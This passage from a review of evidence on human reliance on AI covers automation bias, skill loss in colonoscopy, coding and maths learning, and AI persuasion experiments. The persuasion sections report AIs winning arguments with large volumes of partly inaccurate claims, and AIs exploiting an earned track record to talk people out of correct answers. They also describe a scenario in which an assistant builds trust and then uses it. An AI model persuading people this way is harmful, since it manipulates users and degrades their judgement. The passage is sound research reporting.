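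Moehring found that the radiologists gave the tool too little weight and treated its estimate as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, and a faint shadow makes her think pneumonia is 60% likely. The AI analyses the same shadow and also gives 60%. If the two estimates were independent, she should raise hers to 69%, but because they rest on the same evidence, she should stay near 60%.

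Physicians have also neglected good advice from chatbots. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Physicians would probably have done better by copying its answers, so telling them to trust AI less could have made these results worse.

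There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught a dangerous error, because researchers can't plant such errors in real patients' care.

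### How well people think they did

People who notice an error should become less confident in the answer. Participants in the film and puzzle experiments rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table uses data from the groups that had no money at stake.

| | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Film questions, no AI | 29.6 | 28% |
| Film questions, with AI | 75.9 | 10% |
| Puzzles, no AI | 65.3 | 46% |
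| Puzzles, with AI | 77.0 | about 51% |

People who answered the film questions alone had a good idea of how little they knew, but with AI, confidence was 66 points higher than accuracy. A confidence rating isn't quite a prediction of one's score, but the difference is large. In the puzzle experiment, people were overconfident by about 20 points without AI and about 26 with it, even though AI also raised their scores.

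The film result, like the accuracy figures, depends on the rigged questions. Confidence of 76 would be about right if the AI were right three-quarters of the time, so participants may have brought a reasonable level of trust to a system that didn't warrant it.

The third puzzle experiment gives more direct evidence that people miss errors, because participants rated their confidence after every answer. Average confidence was 82 on puzzles with the chatbot available and 78 without it, and it hardly differed between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong. Still, the answers participants felt surer about were somewhat more likely to be correct.

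Overconfidence can also make people reject good advice. In another of Moehring's experiments, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overruled the AI even when it was 95% sure. In cases where it was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring attributes most of this to the fact-checkers overestimating the quality of their own information. Unlike people in the puzzle and film experiments, who were overconfident in answers they had taken from AI, the fact-checkers were overconfident in their own.

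### Whether better AI does more harm

If people check less as AI improves, a better system could lead to worse decisions. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, found one case of this in an experiment described in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*. He asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. Some had AI that was right 75%, 85% or about 99% of the time, and others had none. Those with AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application and outperformed those with the 85% system, who delegated more to the AI.

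So people do sometimes check less when they know a system is better, as they should under the checking rule. But total harm doesn't necessarily go up. Suppose recruiters follow half of the 75% system's wrong recommendations. It makes 25 errors in 100 recommendations, so 12.5 get through. The 85% system makes 15 errors, so more than 12.5 get through only if recruiters follow over 83% of them, which is possible and close to the rate in the first puzzle experiment. The 99% system makes only one error, so at most one can get through, even if nobody checks anything.

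For a fixed task, harm can rise as AI improves from mediocre to good, but it has to fall as AI approaches perfection. However, people may give a better system riskier tasks. A hospital that used a mediocre system only to book appointments might let an excellent one choose drug doses. With these numbers, the 99% system would do as much harm as the 75% one if its single error did 12.5 times as much harm. People may also consult a better system far more often. Someone who asked the 99% system 1,250 questions instead of 100, and checked none of the answers, would again accept 12.5 errors, although she would also get many more right answers.

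Unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, chatbot users also rarely know how accurate their system is on the question in front of them, so they may keep checking an excellent system or stop checking a poor one. An experiment that lasts for 44 résumés can't show whether people who stop checking eventually lose the skill.

### Remedies and their costs

A remedy for over-reliance should help people reject wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a warning that led users to reject another fifth of its wrong answers would prevent one mistake in 100 questions. If the warning also led them to reject another 2% of its right answers, it would cause almost two mistakes. These figures assume that users replace every wrong answer they reject with a right one, and every right answer they reject with a wrong one. A study that tests only wrong advice would miss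 the mistakes the warning caused, so the warning would appear to help.

The largest measured improvement comes from the third puzzle experiment, which had 450 participants. Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The share of the AI's wrong answers they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, and the share of its right answers they followed also rose, from 88% to 92%.

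Much of the improvement came from people thinking harder in general. Payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on the one puzzle that each participant did without the chatbot, and from 31% to 46% when the chatbot was wrong. Even with payment and feedback, participants did about 18 percentage points worse with a wrong chatbot than with none.

The puzzle experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, but the film experiments tested money alone. Among people who had AI, money raised the share of correct answers by only five to seven percentage points, for example from 7% to 14% when the advice appeared automatically. It also made people ask for advice a little less often when they had a choice. Feedback may therefore have caused most of the effect in the puzzle experiment, but effort also helps more with solving a puzzle than with naming a turtle's colour in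 a film one has never seen. Feedback requires somebody to know the right answer. An employer can give it on planted errors or on decisions whose outcome soon becomes clear, but a person asking a chatbot about her marriage will rarely get any.

Showing users the AI's uncertainty helped in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic light that both rated its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be very small or quite large.

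The ratings in that trial were an average from three models made by different developers. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's advice, but if they all make the same mistake, the light will still be green. Hospitals would also have to run three more models on every case. And an uncertainty rating is useful only to someone who knows how to combine it with her own judgement. Moehring's radiologists did worse with an uncertain AI than with none.

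Explaining an AI's answer does not always help people notice when it is wrong. A 2021 study by researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that explanations give people a feeling of understanding without making them think. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. An explanation may therefore help if it points to something the user can check quickly, such as a number in a patient's file, but a fluent argument may only make the user more likely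 to agree.

Another approach is to slow people down. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as a checklist or a timer that stops the user from answering too quickly. In an experiment with about 200 people, these worked better than explanations when a simulated AI gave wrong advice. But participants disliked them, and the people who benefited most were those already inclined to think hard. Riva expects professionals in medicine or law to put up with such obstacles and ordinary users to abandon products that have them. A 30-second delay on each of 100 answers also adds up to 50 minutes, and if the AI is right 98% of the time, the user spends 49 of those minutes on correct answers.

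Having to answer before seeing the AI's answer would also slow people down. Steven Shaw told Dolan he recommended this for users who want to protect their critical thinking, but none of his three experiments tested it. It would probably make people notice more disagreements with the AI, but it might also make them cling to their own mistakes, which would not have helped the fact-checkers who overruled a 95% estimate. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, although moving further would have made them more accurate.

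Training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the 44 physicians did worse with flawed advice even after a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. Moehring thinks people could learn to combine probabilities better, but he calls this hard. He also suggests training the AI to concentrate on information its users tend to overlook. Radiologists could then treat its opinion as separate evidence, which his experiment found they already do.

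## Do skills fade when AI does the work?

The argument that people will lose the ability to check AI assumes that skills fade when a machine does the work. A doctor might lose a skill she once had, a student might never learn it, and someone else might keep the skill but give up sooner without AI's help. All three would do badly on a test without AI, so these effects are easy to confuse, but they call for different responses. The doctor needs practice, the student needs teaching, and the person who gives up may only need motivation.

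Loss is the hardest of these to demonstrate, because a researcher has to measure people's unaided skill before and after they start using AI, then compare the change with that of similar people who never used it. The best-known study has no such comparison group.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel on live video and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

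In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy in both periods. That is somewhat reassuring, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest change.

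All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could also have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they could adjust only for what they had recorded, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they don't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which could affect how many adenomas they found. It is also unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a "signal", its term for evidence from a single study or a design open to such problems.

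Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the researchers think constant exposure to AI can leave doctors less motivated and less focused when it is off. The doctors had been practising for 28 years on average, so reduced motivation and focus seem a more likely explanation than losing the ability to recognise adenomas within three months.

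A Norwegian trial found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
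| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Both results could be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors no longer use AI. But the experienced Norwegians never found more polyps with AI, so they may not have relied on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they had about 17 months' more practice by the final phase, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 colonoscopies in that phase.

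Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, where detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a "reassuring signal", although three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss of skill there too.

A hospital could accept some loss of skill if AI helped enough when it was in use. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI also lowers detection by 6 points whenever it is off, average detection still rises as long as the hospital uses AI for more than about 43% of colonoscopies. But if the doctors in those trials had also become 6 points worse without AI, then AI raised detection only about 2 points above their original level, and the hospital would have to use it for more than about 74%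 of colonoscopies to gain overall. Zhou considers it hard to establish whether the doctors had become worse without looking into the design of each trial.

Clearer evidence of forgetting comes from older software. In 2018 the information systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. A skill is much more likely to fade over ten years than over three months, and nobody has used a modern chatbot for ten years.

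### Learning with AI's help

Testing whether people learn a new skill takes less time than testing whether they lose an old one, so the experiments on learning are better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. They had to write two small programs using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the programs for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The group with the assistant finished the programs about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

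Anthropic sorted the AI users by how they worked. Going by its published scores, the 12 who asked the assistant to explain things did as well as the people without AI, averaging about 69%, while the 12 who left the coding or debugging to it averaged about 33%. But the engineers chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. Those who let the AI write the code and then asked questions about it had the highest average, 86%, but only two people worked this way. The engineers also took the quiz minutes after the task, so their scores can't show how good they would be after a year of working with Trio.

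In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code that AI has written for them. They had 54 students build a variant of tic-tac-toe, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students who used the agent produced better programs faster but did much worse on questions about their own code. With the agent, students who knew little about programming submitted work as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, so a teacher or employer could not have told them apart by looking only at the finished program.

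*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between performance and learning among nearly 1,000 high-school students. The trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some students practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version that gave hints without giving away the answer (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*). In the table, 100 is the average score of students without AI.

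| | Practice | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Standard chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor version | 227 | about 100 |

The tutor version avoided most of the harm, but its users learned no more than students who had practised alone. A school that looked only at practice scores would wrongly conclude that both chatbots were teaching mathematics. It could not rely on students to notice the mistake either, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

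AI can also improve people's skills when they still do the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures, a large effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

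Outside experiments, most students have a standard chatbot, and nobody makes them ask for hints. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), by Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and researchers at McGraw Hill, analyses ten years of data from the company's mathematics platform, ALEKS. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the share of word problems students got right on supervised placement tests fell from about 80% to about 60%, while their graphing did not get worse. That makes a general decline in mathematics an unlikely explanation, although the researchers couldn't see whether anyone was using AI. The size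 of the fall is also uncertain, because FutureEd describes it as a 25% reduction in the odds of a right answer, which would lower 80% only to 75%.

Some people may be able to use AI heavily and still learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of AI use were associated with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions. The best programmers may use AI in a way that doesn't replace practice. Or, because those competitions don't allow AI, only people who had kept practising may have been good enough to qualify.

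### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when AI help stops. In their first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12 problems and could get the right answer just by asking. The researchers then removed it without warning. They repeated the experiment with 667 people, and ran a third in which 201 people answered questions about short texts. The table shows the results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

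| | Solved, had AI before | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, had AI before | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could easily have been chance. The best evidence that people give up sooner therefore comes from the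 reading experiment, the smallest of the three.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. This comparison could still hide some harm from hints, because the groups may have differed from the start. People who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89%, 12 points more than people who never had it. They can't have learned much from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably already better at fractions or more motivated, although the groups' earlier test scores did not differ significantly. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less motivated to begin with.

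Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working without it feels harder and they turn to it again. If so, people could stop checking AI's work while they still know how. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and there are simpler ones. People without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 similar fraction problems, which may be why they did better on the last three. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they lost nothing by skipping problems. An accountant whose software fails the day before a tax deadline has a much better reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

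### The MIT essay study

People often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, as evidence that AI harms thinking. Its 54 participants wrote essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects lingered when they later wrote without it. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

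Most of these results are what one would expect if ChatGPT wrote much of the text. People remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted, and pasting takes less thought. Lower brain activity during an easier task doesn't show that someone has become less able to do the harder one. Only the lingering effects could show that, and they come from a final session with 18 people, some of whom had not used ChatGPT in earlier sessions. Those who had were writing without help for the first time in the experiment, while the people they were compared with had already practised it. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also raise concerns about the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistent reporting and whether the results can be reproduced. The study is weak evidence of lost skill, and the programming and mathematics trials provide much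 stronger evidence about learning.

### Which skills people still need

People have also lost skills to older tools. Rinta-Kahila says satellite navigation, for example, has made people worse at finding their way. Most drivers seem to accept this, and they have good reasons. A driver who follows a wrong route usually finds out, because she isn't where she meant to be. If her phone dies, she can ask someone for directions.

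People who use calculators no longer need long multiplication, but they still need to be able to estimate. If someone means to multiply 48 by 21 but types 210 instead of 21, the screen shows 10,080. That looks plausible unless she knows the answer should be close to 50 times 20, or 1,000.

Debugging is probably programming's equivalent of estimating. An engineer may never again need to remember a command's exact syntax, but she has to recognise when AI has written code that will delete a database. It is unclear whether people can learn to do this without writing much code themselves. Anthropic suspects that the engineers without AI did better on the debugging questions because they made more errors and had to fix them, which fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a system by running it.

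Fading skills may do more harm on ordinary days, when the AI is working, than on days when it is unavailable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI finds 90% of polyps, a doctor working alone finds 70%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 3 polyps in 100. If the doctor's own rate falls to 50%, together they miss 5 in 100, and on a day without AI she misses 50 instead of 30. Her lost skill therefore adds 2 missed polyps per 100 on an ordinary day and 20 on a day without AI. Unless the AI is down more than about 9% of the time, most of these extra misses happen while it is working.

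She still does far better with the AI than she did alone, so this isn't a reason to get rid of it. But the example assumes that she and the AI miss different polyps. If the AI tends to miss the same flat, pale ones she does, she adds less to begin with, and the skill she most needs to keep is spotting the few that only she would catch. A test of how many adenomas doctors find without AI, like the one in Poland, doesn't measure that skill directly.

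The need for unaided skill during an outage depends largely on whether the work can wait. When it can't, as in the aircraft Bainbridge discusses, someone on duty needs recent practice without the machine. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the system is running again, so it may need only a few doctors who can manage without AI, provided it still trains new ones.

Children need some skills that adults could safely lose. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though fractions may seem like something to leave to a calculator. An adult who already understands algebra loses little if she gets out of practice with fractions. In the ALEKS data, fifth-graders spent as long on word problems as they had before ChatGPT, but the time fell by 9% among middle-schoolers and by 31% among high-schoolers. The largest drop among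 schoolchildren therefore came at an age when many are still learning algebra.

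## How far can AI change people's minds?

A chatbot may change someone's mind because it argued well or because the person was easy to persuade. Some people worry that dependence on AI makes people easier to persuade, but most experiments measure how persuasive the AI is. Researchers typically ask people for their opinion before and after one conversation with an AI, then compare the change with that of a control group who chatted about something else. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. To show that the public has become easier to persuade, researchers would have to find that the same arguments change people's opinions more after they have come to rely on AI.

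### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The best evidence that AI is a strong persuader comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a project of the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people recruited online exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for a position on one of ten British policy issues. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI.

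In the first experiment, the human persuaders were ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. Even so, the debaters shifted opinions by 6.0 points less than AI, which averaged about 14 points over the first two experiments. Skill varied little within each human group, and no individual persuader beat the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. Some of them may have moved only a few points, from mild opposition to mild support.

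The debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were, so the second experiment gave them a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The third experiment tested 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They trailed by 5.9 points.

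The second experiment also included an AI that had to write short messages and wait before sending them, to match the debaters.

| | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

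When AI was restricted to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It may still have had a lead over people in general, because debaters without coaching had been further behind in a separate experiment. The restriction changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

The rules of the experiment may have widened the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster than these debaters, though probably slower than an AI that writes 294 words in under a second.

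### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

A longer message can hold more factual claims, true or false. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to identify every verifiable claim and check it against the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

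People's ratings of their partners fit this explanation. When the AI had to be brief, its ratings for making strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as its ratings for being enjoyable or understanding. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but this worked no better than giving information.

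The researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so something else about long, quick messages could be responsible. If claims do cause the effect, it is unclear how. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. That would be the most worrying explanation, because a long list would work equally well for a bad case.

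Additional claims also seem to have diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the effect against the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37, a little more than one and a half doublings, came with 4.2 extra points, or roughly 2.6 per doubling. An AI that made 74 claims would gain about another 2.6 points, if the reader read them all.

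Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

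Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so developers who train an AI to persuade may reduce its accuracy without meaning to. This supports Barnes's argument that it is easier to train an AI to persuade people than to explain things correctly, but the weaker effect of tailoring gives less support to her picture of a companion that gains influence by knowing its user well.

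In 2024 Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Their 2026 preprint reports that language models can also convince people to believe in them.

### From opinions to actions

People who change their minds about a policy may not act on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked about donating with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, or talked with an AI about something else. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. In the conversations about donating, the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

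People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

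The sum donated in the experiment was small, and the money came from the researchers. The firm's canvassers had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and those donors gave their own money. The experiment also required the canvassers to type. It shows that AI is better at raising small sums by text message, which matters to charities and campaigns that raise money that way, but it can't show whether AI would do better on a doorstep.

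An AI conversation that changes someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found no correlation between how much a conversation changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. In one of its studies, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.85) but not with behaviour (−0.16). Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to act, for example by signing a petition. So an AI that moves opinions by 14 points would not necessarily move votes by anywhere near as much.

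Lin and colleagues published a study of AI conversations with voters in *Nature* in 2025. A 2026 preprint by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examines commercial persuasion, where the outcome is a sale, which is easier to observe than a vote.

### What remains after ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments re-rated their attitudes, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

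The researchers registered a plan in advance for the original experiments, but not for this follow-up. Still, the remaining 1.9 points count against the suspicion that participants in this kind of research only say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, since few people would keep that up for ten months.

Earlier follow-ups were shorter. In the 2025 political study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If it kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, so the effect may fade quickly at first and then slowly, although the two studies used different issues and models. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, note that Costello's participants reduced their belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the reduction hadn't changed significantly after two months. Detailed evidence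 against a particular false belief may have a longer-lasting effect than a case for one side of a policy debate.

Some studies describe an effect as lasting after only two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 47 participants left at its follow-up after 14 to 16 days. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) studied 400 people and found that a conversation's effect on how open they were to being wrong had not faded at all after 14 days. These effects may last, but two weeks is too short to tell.

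Regular conversations could make up for the fading. Suppose that each one shifts someone's opinion by 10 points and that 40% of the shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the total shift from her original opinion would eventually be about 17 points just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which seems unlikely if she has heard the arguments before. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

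### What a good record does

Dependence might also make each conversation more persuasive. The most direct evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, an AI argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

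The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, that conversation was about a question they had been unsure of. In the third, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI always argued for a false answer.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
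| Unsure, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right, told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and right, not told | 38% | 48% |

People who never learned the correct answers were about as likely to follow an AI that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. People who ask a chatbot about their career or marriage usually don't learn the correct answer either.

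Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see mistakes, rather than building up through good experience. In their fourth experiment, when the AI disagreed with people in the first conversation, before it had a track record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers, they did so 90% of the time. This was not a statistically significant increase, but the high starting rate left little room for one.

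The third experiment used a harder test, which left more room for a difference between groups to show. Researchers randomly assigned people to two groups that talked to equally accurate AIs, but only one group learned that the AI had been right four times. In that group, 67% then gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, compared with 38% in the other. This seems to be the best evidence that a proven record makes people easier to persuade. It is also a small version of Barnes's scenario, in which an assistant earns trust on questions that users can check and then uses that trust on others. However, the feedback also showed people that they had been confidently wrong about some questions, so they may have trusted themselves less as well as trusting the AI more.

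Human advisers gained much less from being right. In the fourth experiment, 51% of people followed a human who had been right four times, and 45% followed one who had been right half of the time. For AI, the figures were 90% and 55%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Or the human advisers, who often didn't understand the answers they had to defend, may have explained them too badly to get credit for being right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer.

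These were five conversations in one sitting, each lasting about a minute in the first experiment. They can't show what happens after a year of daily use, or whether someone who trusts her assistant also becomes easier for a salesman to persuade. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to regular use. The researchers had 770 Italians talk to the same AI about the same topic once a week for four weeks, and measured their trust in AI before each conversation. The published data could help show whether persuasion grows with trust, but only among people willing to keep going, since 2,644 had registered.

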